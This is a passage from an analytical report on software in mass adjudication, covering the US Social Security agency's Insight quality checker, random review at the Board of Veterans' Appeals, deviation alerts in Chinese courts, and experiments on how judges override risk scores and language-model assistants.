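The best figures come from a study of about 50,000 cases, which the appeals office carried out in the first five months after all its analysts had access to Insight. According to the Inspector General's audit, analysts used Insight 55% to 60% of the time, while the officials who decide appeals used it about 25% of the time. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The users' cases took 4.7 days less on average. The officials sent back 12.6% of the users' cases for more work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases.

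Those are large differences, but analysts chose whether to use the tool. Careful or technically confident analysts may have been more likely to use it, and they might have had fewer cases returned even without it. Some analysts may also have skipped it for the messiest files. The office could have avoided these biases by switching Insight on for a random half of the cases.

It is also unclear whether the extra 0.2 errors per case were real errors. In a separate study, the office examined two types of Insight alert and found that more than 86% of those alerts were correct. This share, called precision, measures how often alerts are false alarms, but not how many errors get no alert. One user told the auditors about a decision with several legal errors, none of which Insight had found.

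At the hearing offices, the agency mainly counted how often people used Insight, which was 6,636 times between April and August 2018. One aim was to reduce remands, which are decisions that the appeals level sends back to a judge. The auditors could not tell whether remands had fallen as a result, because nobody had compared decisions written with and without Insight. In February 2019, after spending more than $3.4 million on the software, the agency told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands because many factors affect them.

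The auditors also surveyed staff with access to Insight, and 302 of 633 replied. The table shows the answers of the 274 who had used it.

| | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing staff (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the alerts accurate | 80% | 80% |
| Found the alerts useful | 76% | 69% |
| Worked faster with Insight | 37% | 10% |
| Worked more slowly | 7% | 23% |

Hearing staff were much less likely to save time with Insight, perhaps because an alert on a finished draft means rewriting part of it. A few extra minutes are worthwhile if they spare someone a wrong decision and months of appeal. This suggests that Insight should be judged on quality rather than speed at that stage, but the hearing offices had not measured quality.

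Hearing offices made Insight compulsory only for fully favourable decisions, although they planned to extend the requirement to denials. Starting with favourable decisions is defensible, because nobody appeals a decision that gives them everything they asked for, so a mistake in it would otherwise go unnoticed. The appeals office also reviews a random sample of favourable decisions before the agency pays, which covered 1.6% of them in fiscal 2014 and 2015. Both checks can stop payments to people who don't qualify, but a person whom a judge wrongly turns down still depends largely on filing an appeal.

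The agency agreed to all three of the auditors' recommendations, which were to develop measures of whether Insight works, decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it, and have its policy department review the alerts, which it had not done before the national launch. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues wrote that formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands was still limited. As of early December 2026, there is no known published comparison of remand rates with and without Insight.

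### Fewer staff and a growing queue

The agency lost about 12% of its staff in a year, from 59,058 in 2024 to 51,825 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). The hearings division went from 7,471 to 7,148, although a reorganisation makes the figures hard to compare. The division that had housed the appeals office no longer has its own line in the 2025 data, so the data don't make clear how many people still review decisions.

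*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) criticises the combination of mass layoffs and rapid AI deployment across the federal government as a hasty technological fix. The Social Security Administration's main tools predate the layoffs, but fewer people are now left to act on their output.

The number of judges on duty fell from 990 in October 2025 to 922 in July 2026. In the spring and summer, each available judge closed about two cases per working day, or one every four hours. That is far more time than the six minutes per application in Strasbourg, though it has to cover a hearing as well as the file. The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports judges completing nearly 20% more cases per day, but the offices still fell behind. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, they received about 432,000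 hearing requests and closed 348,000, so the backlog grew by 30%. July was the first month of that fiscal year in which they closed more than they received. Allsup, which represents claimants, reports in *As SSA Projects 24% Increase In Pending Disability Hearings* (2026) that in May the agency still projected 349,000 pending cases by the end of the fiscal year. The backlog had already passed that level in March.

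The queue for hearings grew partly because state offices processed initial claims faster, so their refusals reached judges sooner. *Social Security Hearing Updates 2026* (2026), from another firm of representatives, gives this as the main cause. The backlog of initial claims fell from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Its summary of the agency's results includes a 72-day fall in the average wait for a hearing since 2024 but omits the longer queue. Average processing times cover only finished cases, so they are slow to reflect growing delays. Among cases still waiting, the share older than 180 days rose from 30% to 38% between October and July.

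In October 2026, the agency redesigned the documents it issues for certain fully favourable hearing decisions, as Newsroom America reported in *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026). Glaze and colleagues credit much of Insight's accuracy in extracting findings to the fixed order of the old templates. If the new documents arrange the findings differently, Insight's alerts, which were right 86% of the time, may become less accurate, and the agency would need to test them again.

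The agency is also planning more software. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes support for improving the agency's case system and a tool that analyses medical records. On its website, the agency now calls all this ["super intelligence"](Social Security Administration) and links to a strategy, a compliance plan and a list of uses.

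### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The strongest evidence on auditing decisions at this scale comes from a different agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and involves no AI. The Board decides disputes over benefits for former soldiers. For years it drew 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time staff lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases that came back after an appeal.

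*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined the Board's quality review using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, interviews with officials, and internal records obtained under freedom of information law. David Ames, one of the four researchers, had headed the Board's quality review office, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System*.

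Their method is simple because the Board had in effect run an experiment by choosing at random which drafts the lawyers read. The reviewed decisions and the others should therefore have been alike in every other way. If the reviews caught the errors that matter, veterans should have appealed against the reviewed decisions less often, and courts should have reversed fewer of them. With this many cases, even a small benefit would be detectable. For example, if 5% of all decisions ended in reversal, a drop of half a percentage point among 30,000 reviewed ones would be easy to distinguish from chance.

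They found no appreciable effect on either appeals or reversals.

The Board's internal accuracy scores were nonetheless high. High scores and frequent reversals can have an innocent explanation, because the people who appeal are mostly those with a grievance. Suppose reviewers find errors in 60 of 1,000 decisions, so the score is 94%. Veterans appeal 100 of the 1,000, and the court reverses 70. The court then reverses 70% of the appealed decisions but only 7% of all decisions, so the 94% score and the 70% reversal rate could both be correct.

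Because cases were selected for review at random, reversals can be compared between the reviewed and unreviewed groups. In this example, if the 60 decisions in which reviewers found errors were among the 70 that the court would have reversed, and the judges fixed them, only ten reversals would remain in the reviewed group. If 70 remain, either the reviewers were finding different errors from the court, or their memos were not leading to effective corrections. The actual study found the second kind of result.

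Ho and colleagues conclude from the internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because scoring well on "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. Each error a reviewer records lowers the score on which the organisation is judged, so the easiest way to keep the score high is to record only indisputable mistakes and let doubtful reasoning pass. A court may well send a case back for that kind of reasoning, for example because the judge never explained why a doctor's opinion carried no weight.

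This is a serious problem for random audits. Random selection guarantees a fair sample but not strict readers. If Colombia's Constitutional Court had its own staff re-read 300 unflagged files, and its managers treated every missed case as a mark against them, finding no missed cases might mean only that the readers defined "grave" narrowly. Insight's figures call for the same caution because the appeals office developed the tool, its experts put together the alerts, and its officials decided which analysts' cases to return.

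Some protections are fairly easy to add. People outside the organisation could define what counts as an error and read at least part of the sample. Managers could reward reviewers for errors that outsiders later confirm, instead of rewarding the organisation for a low count. The best protection would be an audit that, like the veterans study, tracks whether reviewed cases do better on appeal. The reviewers' managers don't control appeal results, although these are an imperfect measure too, since Glaze and colleagues show that federal courts in different districts send disability cases back for different reasons.

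### Do the alerts steer judges?

There is a good case for software that checks people's work. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that disability judges differ widely, in ways that seem to depend more on the judge than on the claimant. The appeals office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. People under pressure had developed shortcuts that skipped steps in the rules and usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. An alert about a skipped step is a good remedy, and the judge can still ignore it. If Insight misses an error, the decision is no worse than it would have been without the software, as long as people still read it properly. A report with no alerts could make them read less carefully, which would be another case of automation bias.

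Judges and writers may learn to clear the software's alerts without reconsidering the claim. Suppose the software flags a draft denial because it never discusses the claimant's back pain. The judge can go back to the medical records and reconsider, or the writer can add two sentences saying that the pain does not prevent light work. Either response clears the alert, but the added sentences make the decision harder to overturn without making it more likely to be right.

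The alerts could also tilt outcomes unintentionally. If denials tended to trigger five alerts and approvals one, a busy judge would have a small reason to approve, and the reverse pattern would give a reason to deny. The agency's policy department had not reviewed the alerts when they went into national use, so for a time the tool spread the appeals office's interpretation of the rules to every hearing office. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that algorithms can be used to govern a bureaucracy from within, and the alerts are a good example. This use may be legitimate, since judges have to follow agency policy anyway, but the policy in the alerts should then be correct and open to challenge.

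Insight's alerts are at least limited to gaps and contradictions within a decision, whereas some Chinese courts alert judges when a judgment looks unusual compared with similar cases, which puts pressure on the judge's choice of outcome.

No one has shown either the benefit or the steering at the hearing level, but the agency probably has the records to look for both. It introduced Insight at five hearing sites in September 2017 and in the remaining offices over the following year. Researchers could compare offices that had it with those that did not yet have it, to see whether remands fell and whether the share of claims approved changed. They could also compare drafts before and after an alert. If writers mostly added sentences and judges rarely changed a finding, Insight would be improving the paperwork more than the decisions.

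## China: software that sorts cases and flags unusual judgments

Software in some Chinese courts, unlike Insight in US benefits hearings, compares a judge's draft with other judges' decisions in similar cases. If the draft is unusual, the software warns the judge and may also inform the judge's superiors. A judge who keeps the draft may have to defend it, which can take more effort than changing it.

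### More cases, hardly more judges

Since May 2015, Chinese courts have had to register any lawsuit that meets the formal requirements. Before that, they examined lawsuits first and could turn them away. According to Jia (贾, 2024) in *论数字法院* ("On digital courts"), the national caseload rose from more than 13 million in 2012 to more than 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly grew. These figures start three years before the registration change, so they don't show how much of the rise the change caused. A personnel reform had also restricted who could serve as a judge, and the law professor Zhuhao Wang says the limited number of judges is a major challenge for the courts.

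Jia is president of Shanghai's High People's Court and a leading advocate of court software, so this is the official case for it. In 2022, judges in the lowest courts closed 274 cases each on average, and those in the busiest province closed more than 400. A judge who works 1,800 hours a year would have about six and a half hours per case at the average rate and four and a half at the higher one. That time has to cover the hearing and the written judgment, but US disability judges have less time per case. Workload may explain why courts want help with drafting, but not why they want software that checks on judges.

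*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) gives another reason. Court presidents and division heads used to approve judgments before they were issued, which led to widespread corruption and interference. Reforms from 2015 took away that power and made judges answerable for life for the quality of their cases. These leaders then feared inconsistent rulings and a loss of control over sensitive cases. They still had a duty to supervise, but many feared that doing so would look like illegal interference, and software gave them an approved way to do it.

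Court leaders have since regained some influence over judgments. According to Fan's (樊, 2025) *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The operation and logic of trial management"), courts have since 2023 promoted review by leaders and a system of quality indicators, which may conflict with the earlier aim of making judges responsible for their own cases.

### Simple, complex and sensitive cases

Chinese courts separate simple cases from complex ones so that they can handle the simple ones faster. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) encourage courts to automate this step. They list it with administrative chores such as classifying electronic files, and they set no criteria for the software and no specific human check on how it sorts cases.

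Some of the criteria come from procedural law, which reserves the simplified procedure for disputes with clear facts and little disagreement. Jia describes software that looks for cases under the wrong procedure, such as those in which the court had to notify a party by public announcement but did not switch to the ordinary procedure in time. A program can check that reliably because the court's records show both steps. It is much harder to tell from a complaint whether the facts are clear, since the other side may dispute them later.

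Shanghai started with cases whose facts fit a standard form. The software extracts the relevant points from the complaint and evidence, separates agreed points from disputed ones and produces a partly formatted judgment. Unusual claims don't fit such a form, and Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, cites reports from litigants that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unconventional claims. That would be a worse error than putting a case on the wrong track, because a judge can move a case to another track but may never see a rejected claim.

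Courts also identify politically sensitive cases, and the criteria for these are better documented. National rules name four types: group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a major impact on society, cases that may conflict with earlier decisions of the same or a higher court, and cases where someone has accused the judge of wrongdoing. In Jiangxi province, staff used to pick these out case by case, and the leadership learned of some too late. The city of Yibin, in Sichuan, turned the types into lists of specific features, such as a large number of litigants in a labour dispute or a government department as a party. Its software applies the lists with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

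In Yibin, a person has to confirm the result. The software sends a flagged case to a court leader, who either chooses a supervisory measure from a menu or records a decision not to supervise. If the leader doesn't respond, the software records that too. Judges and filing staff can flag cases that the software missed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* adds that each court can decide in advance which kinds of case trigger a flag.

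This is a stricter check than a clerk's one-click approval, because the leader has to leave a record either way. But the record also gives the leader a reason to supervise when in doubt, since it will identify them if a case they chose not to supervise later causes trouble.

### From a draft to an alert

To compare judgments, the software first searches for similar cases. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that could suggest similar cases automatically, according to a count cited in *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under observation") (Fan 樊, 2024). The count doesn't measure how often judges used this function or how good the suggestions were.

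The Shanghai High Court's (上海高院) tender document *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, from 2025 or later, specifies a newer version built on a large language model. The model would break a case down into claims and facts, compare these with a national case library and score each match. The system would discard matches below 70 points and list first those that resemble the case in its claims, facts and disputed issues. Judges could mark a suggestion as inaccurate. The document sets out what the court wanted to buy, so it is not evidence that the system works.

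A deviation alert also requires the software to work out what a normal outcome would be. For *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-assisted judicial decisions"), for example, researchers trained a model on 460,486 published judgments to predict the sentence in a criminal case, then used a measure of deviation to flag judgments with unusual sentences. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, which is enough to illustrate the method but too few to show how often it raises a false alarm.

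Suppose similar thefts usually lead to 8 to 14 months in prison. The software would flag a draft sentence of 24 months, but not one of 11 months for a defendant who had acted under threats and deserved four months. It finds departures from the usual result, which may or may not be errors, and gives no warning when a judge wrongly treats an exceptional case as a normal one.

In some courts the alert also reaches the judge's superiors. Fan describes systems that build a model from similar cases and warn when a draft judgment departs from it substantially, so that court leaders can step in. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop such warnings. They were still not standard in 2024, when Xiao, Ji and Niu (肖, 及 and 牛, 2024), in *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From experience to digital reason"), proposed adding them to similar-case platforms. The three, who all work at a district court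 in Shanghai, also saw problems with the platforms' data and algorithms, and with how the platforms are used as a reference.

Many alerts flag specific errors rather than unusual outcomes. By June 2024, Shanghai's courts had built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320 in their systems, according to Jia. Some look for a wrong legal citation, or for two judgments that compensate a victim twice for the same loss. One looks for people who have paid their debts but are still banned from luxury spending. A judge can check such an alert against the file in minutes and will usually welcome it. An alert about an unusually light sentence is much harder to check, because the file doesn't show what the sentence should have been.

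### Who has to explain

The effect of an alert depends on what happens if the judge does nothing, and courts have made quite different choices.

| Court | Reason for the alert | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Yibin (Papagianneas) | Sensitive case | The system records the leader's failure to respond |
| Yibin (Papagianneas) | Procedural breach, such as a missed deadline | The system can freeze the case until a leader releases it |
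| Shanghai, planned (Shanghai High Court) | Risky wording in a document about to go to the parties | The document goes out after 24 hours |
| Courts in Luo's research (Luo) | Draft departs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines | The judge cannot proceed without justifying the departure to the leadership |

A busy judge can easily ignore the planned Shanghai alert, and many judges may do so. A judge who ignores the alerts that Luo describes, however, can't finish the case.

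Luo's account draws on fieldwork and documents. A provincial high court described the change to Luo as moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In one court in Jiangsu province, judges said a drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice" and left little room for their own views. Luo does not say how many courts require judges to explain a departure. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, makes the broader claim that a Supreme People's Court rule obliges judges across China to follow the AI's advice or explain in writing why they did not.

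The 2022 opinions do not support that broader claim, since they give every user the right to decline AI assistance. The duty to look for similar cases comes from other rules, and Fan describes mandatory searches and written search reports for some cases. Those rules can have much the same effect without mentioning AI. If a judge must report on similar cases, and software supplies both the cases and a draft report, a judge who declines to use it has much more work to do.

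The best evidence on how judges respond when they are allowed to disagree comes from appeals in Jiangxi. When a higher court overturns a ruling there, the platform prompts the original judge to reply and allows that judge to object. In its own report, which Papagianneas analyses, the province admits that lower-court judges were reluctant to object and that appeal judges disliked their objections. Some local courts also made little use of the platform. There are no known published figures on how often Chinese judges keep a draft after a deviation alert.

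### What the 2022 opinions settle

The Supreme People's Court states in its opinions that AI may never decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. AI results are for "supplemental references only", and whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it. Brazil's rules follow the same principle.

But the opinions also encourage courts to develop software that warns of departures from judging standards. They allow courts to use AI results as a reference when supervising judges, as well as when deciding cases. A judge can switch off an assistant that suggests a sentence, but the opinions give judges no clear right to switch off an alert that goes to their court president, who is also a user of the software.

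Transparency also has a limited meaning here. The opinions require AI systems to be open to examination by the relevant authorities and to come with explanations users can understand. They have no provision for telling a defendant that an alert preceded a harsher sentence. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue more generally that Chinese and common-law courts mean quite different things by terms such as "transparency" and "fairness".

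Later rules have done little to fill these gaps. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more work on digital courts. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* reports that in the same year, the Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers to disclose their use of AI in a civil case and then issued trial guidelines for litigants. It also notes that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) describes the Supreme People's Court's first document on AI disputes, published in September 2026. The document covers lawsuits over matters such as deepfakes and self-driving cars but does not regulate the courts' own tools.

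The tools are also doing more of the writing. Luo calls fully AI-written judgments experimental but says their use is growing fast. Under the Shanghai tender, software would predict the likely outcome of a case, prompt the judge to confirm it and then offer a matching draft. For some rulings, it would also record how often judges adopt the AI's text and what they change, to improve the templates. This would give Shanghai something close to an override rate, which few of the courts described so far are known to collect. If courts also used that figure to appraise judges, it would soon become unreliable.

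### The price of an override

A clerk in Brasília who rejects Victor's theme has to find another one, but has no known duty to justify the rejection to a superior. A Chinese judge who departs from the usual result may have to write an explanation and wait for a leader to read it. If leaders in Yibin disagree with a ruling, they cannot change it themselves and must refer the disagreement to a meeting of experienced judges or the court's adjudication committee. But they can replace the judge if they think it necessary.

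Appraisals add to the pressure to conform. Fan explains that the results affect judges' rank, bonuses and whether they remain judges, and concludes that a purely self-interested judge does best by using as little discretion as possible. Following similar cases is also easier to defend than departing from them, though judges bear lifelong responsibility and can still be blamed years later for wrongly conforming.

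The harm from this depends on how many departures are justified. Suppose a court issues 10,000 judgments, of which 100 are arbitrary and 400 are unusual for good reasons. The software flags 60 of the arbitrary judgments and 300 of the justified ones, because both kinds look unusual. If every alert about an arbitrary judgment led to a correction, the court would fix 60 judgments. But if judges also changed just one in five of the flagged justified judgments to avoid explaining them, they would make another 60 worse.

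Judges who know what triggers an alert can adjust a sentence before the software checks it. No alert appears, so an override rate would not reveal the software's influence. The adjusted judgments also join the past judgments that the software compares with later drafts. The normal range may therefore narrow over time, and a sentence that was once unremarkable could trigger an alert a few years later.

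This evidence does not prove that Chinese judges have become more timid. Papagianneas says the official reports on Jiangxi and Yibin, which courts submit as models for others to copy, cannot show how the platforms affect judges' behaviour. A judge who regularly receives silly alerts may learn to dismiss them with a stock sentence. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automating Fairness?* of diminished judicial authority, but they also find that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested, which complicates the common picture of China as a model of digital authoritarianism.

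Judges everywhere are expected to justify unusual decisions, and a written reason can help the losing side appeal. The parties can challenge a reason given in the judgment, but if the judge has to send it only to a court president, the requirement mainly encourages the judge to please the president.

### Alerts against arbitrary and corrupt rulings

Supporters of the alerts may reply that judicial discretion can harm people too. A judge's independence does not help a defendant who receives twice the usual sentence because of the judge's temper. Bribery is also hard to detect from a single case file, because a corrupt judge can write good reasons for a ruling.

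Jia describes a Shanghai example in which court data showed that clients of certain legal representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal. The system put those representatives on a watch list, and court leaders now receive a warning and must review the representatives' cases within a set time. This is a sensible use of the data, since nobody reading one case at a time would notice the pattern. But a high rate can also mean that a lawyer is good or takes mostly minor cases, and Jia does not say how many warnings led to proof of corruption.

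Wu (吴, 2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"), measured how much sentences depend on the judge. In nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing, covering five offences including theft, robbery and fraud, the identity of the judge explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' average, but a few departed from it markedly, some of them for several offences.

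These results support supervising judges by their sentencing patterns rather than by an alert on each draft. Wu recommends respecting the discretion of judges who are near the average and concentrating on the few who are not. Those few are easier to identify from many cases than from one. Suppose sentences for similar thefts typically vary by six months either way, for reasons unrelated to the judge. If a judge added two months to every sentence, nobody could detect it from one case. Over 100 randomly assigned cases, the chance variation in the judge's average shrinks to about 0.6 months, so a two-month excess would stand out clearly. The court could then question the judge about the pattern without asking anyone to defend a single merciful or severe sentence.

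Alerts about individual judges would do less to reduce differences between regions. Jiang and Sun (江 and 孙, 2024), in *司法正义的区差规律* ("Regional differences in justice"), found that judges' discretion had only a limited effect on regional gaps in sentencing, which came mainly from legally relevant factors such as the seriousness of the crimes. They also note that national guidance from 2020 limits similar-case searches to rulings by the Supreme People's Court and by courts in the same province. If courts across a province sentenced too harshly, a judge there who gave a fair sentence might receive the alert.

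The alerts are also a weaker defence against corruption among the leaders who receive them. Leaders' interference was a main reason they lost the power to approve judgments. Yibin's platform records what leaders do, which should discourage abuse, but other researchers cited by Papagianneas found that leaders avoided putting their interventions on record. A leader who wants a particular outcome can still speak to the judge in person, and the software won't flag the resulting sentence if it falls within the normal range.

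## Experiments on how people check and override algorithmic advice

Few of the courts described so far publish how often people reject the software's suggestions, and none is known to publish how often those rejections are correct. Researchers have measured how people respond to such advice in experiments with judges and law students. The most recent experiments involve language models. Older experiments, on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, give the best figures on overrides by working judges.

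### Judges and law students with language models

The largest trial took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and 2.26 million pending cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani rulings and statutes, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

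Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with only the general course. Pakistan records closed cases by district, so the researchers compared districts with many trained judges and districts with few. They estimate that a district with the median share of such judges closed 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the writing stayed the same or improved slightly.

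The trial is good evidence that the tool raised output, but much weaker evidence on how well judges checked its work, because the reported results don't include a count of JudgeGPT's mistakes that judges accepted. If a judge relied on JudgeGPT's misreading of a statute and neither party noticed, there would probably be no appeal. In the chat logs, trained judges asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take a long time to verify, and made more requests to improve or summarise a text. The training seems to have made checking easier by changing what judges asked for.

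The Los Angeles experiment on default judgments did count mistakes. Worledge and colleagues trained the law students for 80 minutes, gave them up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases, and randomly chose which students saw the assistant's recommendations. Students who saw them were more accurate overall, and the published figures can be used to work out which errors the assistant prevented. The table combines the results for the five legal requirements on which at least one file was defective. Each group carried out 204 reviews, and the counts may be off by one or two because the published percentages are rounded.

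| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from students rejecting sound paperwork less often. They raised 58 fewer false alarms but found only eight more defects, and six of them concerned one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint. Each group found three of the six cases in which the chain of ownership of the debt was defective. A court that bought such a tool to catch more bad cases could become more accurate overall and still miss many of them.

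Students using the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements and two points less accurate on the seventh, but these differences are too small to be sure of. The quoted passages may have helped, since earlier research had found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. But the students used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

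### Risk scores are not triage tools

The other evidence from working judges concerns risk scores, which predict what a person will do, such as miss a court date or commit a crime. Checking a triage tool is a different task, because a careful reader can usually tell from the file whether an appeal raises a certain tax question. A judge can't know on the day of the decision whether a defendant would come back to court if released. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody ever finds out, so researchers can't simply count the judge's mistakes.

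Judges can also have good reasons to depart from an accurate score, because the law may let them consider more than risk, whereas a clerk who rejects a correct label has usually made an error.

The override rates in these studies therefore don't predict how often a clerk in Brasília rejects a theme that Victor suggests. But the studies help answer questions that any court with a triage tool faces, such as how much advice changes decisions, whether people override the right suggestions, and what an override rate shows about how well people check.

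### Hiding the score in half the cases

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that combines a defendant's age with eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula then turns the score into a recommendation, such as releasing the defendant without bail or requiring cash bail.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the court used the numbers to determine which files given to judges would include the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this assignment as essentially random. Researchers ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files alone. The judges had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the results of any criminal record search they chose to run, so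 their work was more like a clerk's than it is in most bail hearings.

The table shows how often judges' decisions differed from the recommendation. The Dane County figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), and the Utah figures come from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The Utah paper is about bail, despite its title, and proposes scores that also account for how a defendant would behave if the judge did intervene.

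| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision differed, score hidden | 30.1% | About 58% |
| Decision differed, score shown | 24.5% | About 52% |

The Utah judges were much stricter than the tool. In 46% of the cases where they saw the score, they required cash bail although the tool recommended release. In Dane County, when the recommendation and the judge's decision differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. Yet in both places, showing judges the score brought their decisions about six percentage points closer to the recommendation.

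The Dane County judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 70% when it was hidden, so the advice produced a net change in about one case in 18. The 24.5% override rate alone could lead a manager to think the judge had followed the tool in three-quarters of cases. A court needs a sample of cases with the suggestion hidden to tell whether someone is following the software or would have reached the same answer anyway.

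Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have reoffended. A language model they tested also did worse than the judge, but it dates from 2024 or earlier and is a poor guide to current models.

The county's final results were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that 28% of defendants were arrested for a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change either. Their best guess is that the score didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones well in that county, and that bail deterred only about 5%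 of people from misconduct.

If the score was that weak, the judge lost little by ignoring it in a quarter of cases. The trial can't show what would happen if someone ignored good advice as often. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also notes that the original analysis covers a single judge, whose habits may not be typical.

### Sentencing in Virginia

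An override can also reflect a disagreement about goals. In July 2002, Virginia began statewide risk scoring of certain people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses. A prosecutor or probation officer worked out the score on a paper checklist. For people who scored in the lowest-risk quarter, a box was ticked on the judge's cover sheet to recommend an alternative to jail or prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to algorithmic risk assessments, but with no detectable gain in public safety and no drop in incarceration. In the 2019 version, they isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing people who scored just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were otherwise nearly identical. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and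 their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after 2002.

Judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

Much of this was due to age. Young people reoffend more, so the checklist gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Simulations suggest it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

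These overrides made the system worse at preventing crime, but many people would call them just. Court staff can override a triage tool for similar reasons. For instance, a clerk might move a case up the queue because the claimant is elderly and the tool doesn't consider age. If the court records only that the clerk changed the ranking, a sensible exception looks the same as a mistake. Having the clerk choose a short reason from a list would help distinguish them.

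Discretion can also reintroduce bias. In Virginia, judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black.

### Bail judges who overruled the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most direct test of whether overrides help. It covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report showed the tool's recommendation along with other details, such as a description of the charges and any signs of mental illness.

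Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The overall override rate was 18% because the tool recommended release far more often than detention.

Angelova and colleagues estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the same number of people as the judges did. Comparing raw results would be unfair because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct. The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, which made it possible to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If a strict judge and a lenient judge receive similar defendants, the people whom only the lenient judge releases give an idea of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved.

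About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by picking people to release at random. The other 10% did better than the tool.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

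The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became stricter with other defendants. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few shifts, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The stronger judges showed no such drop.

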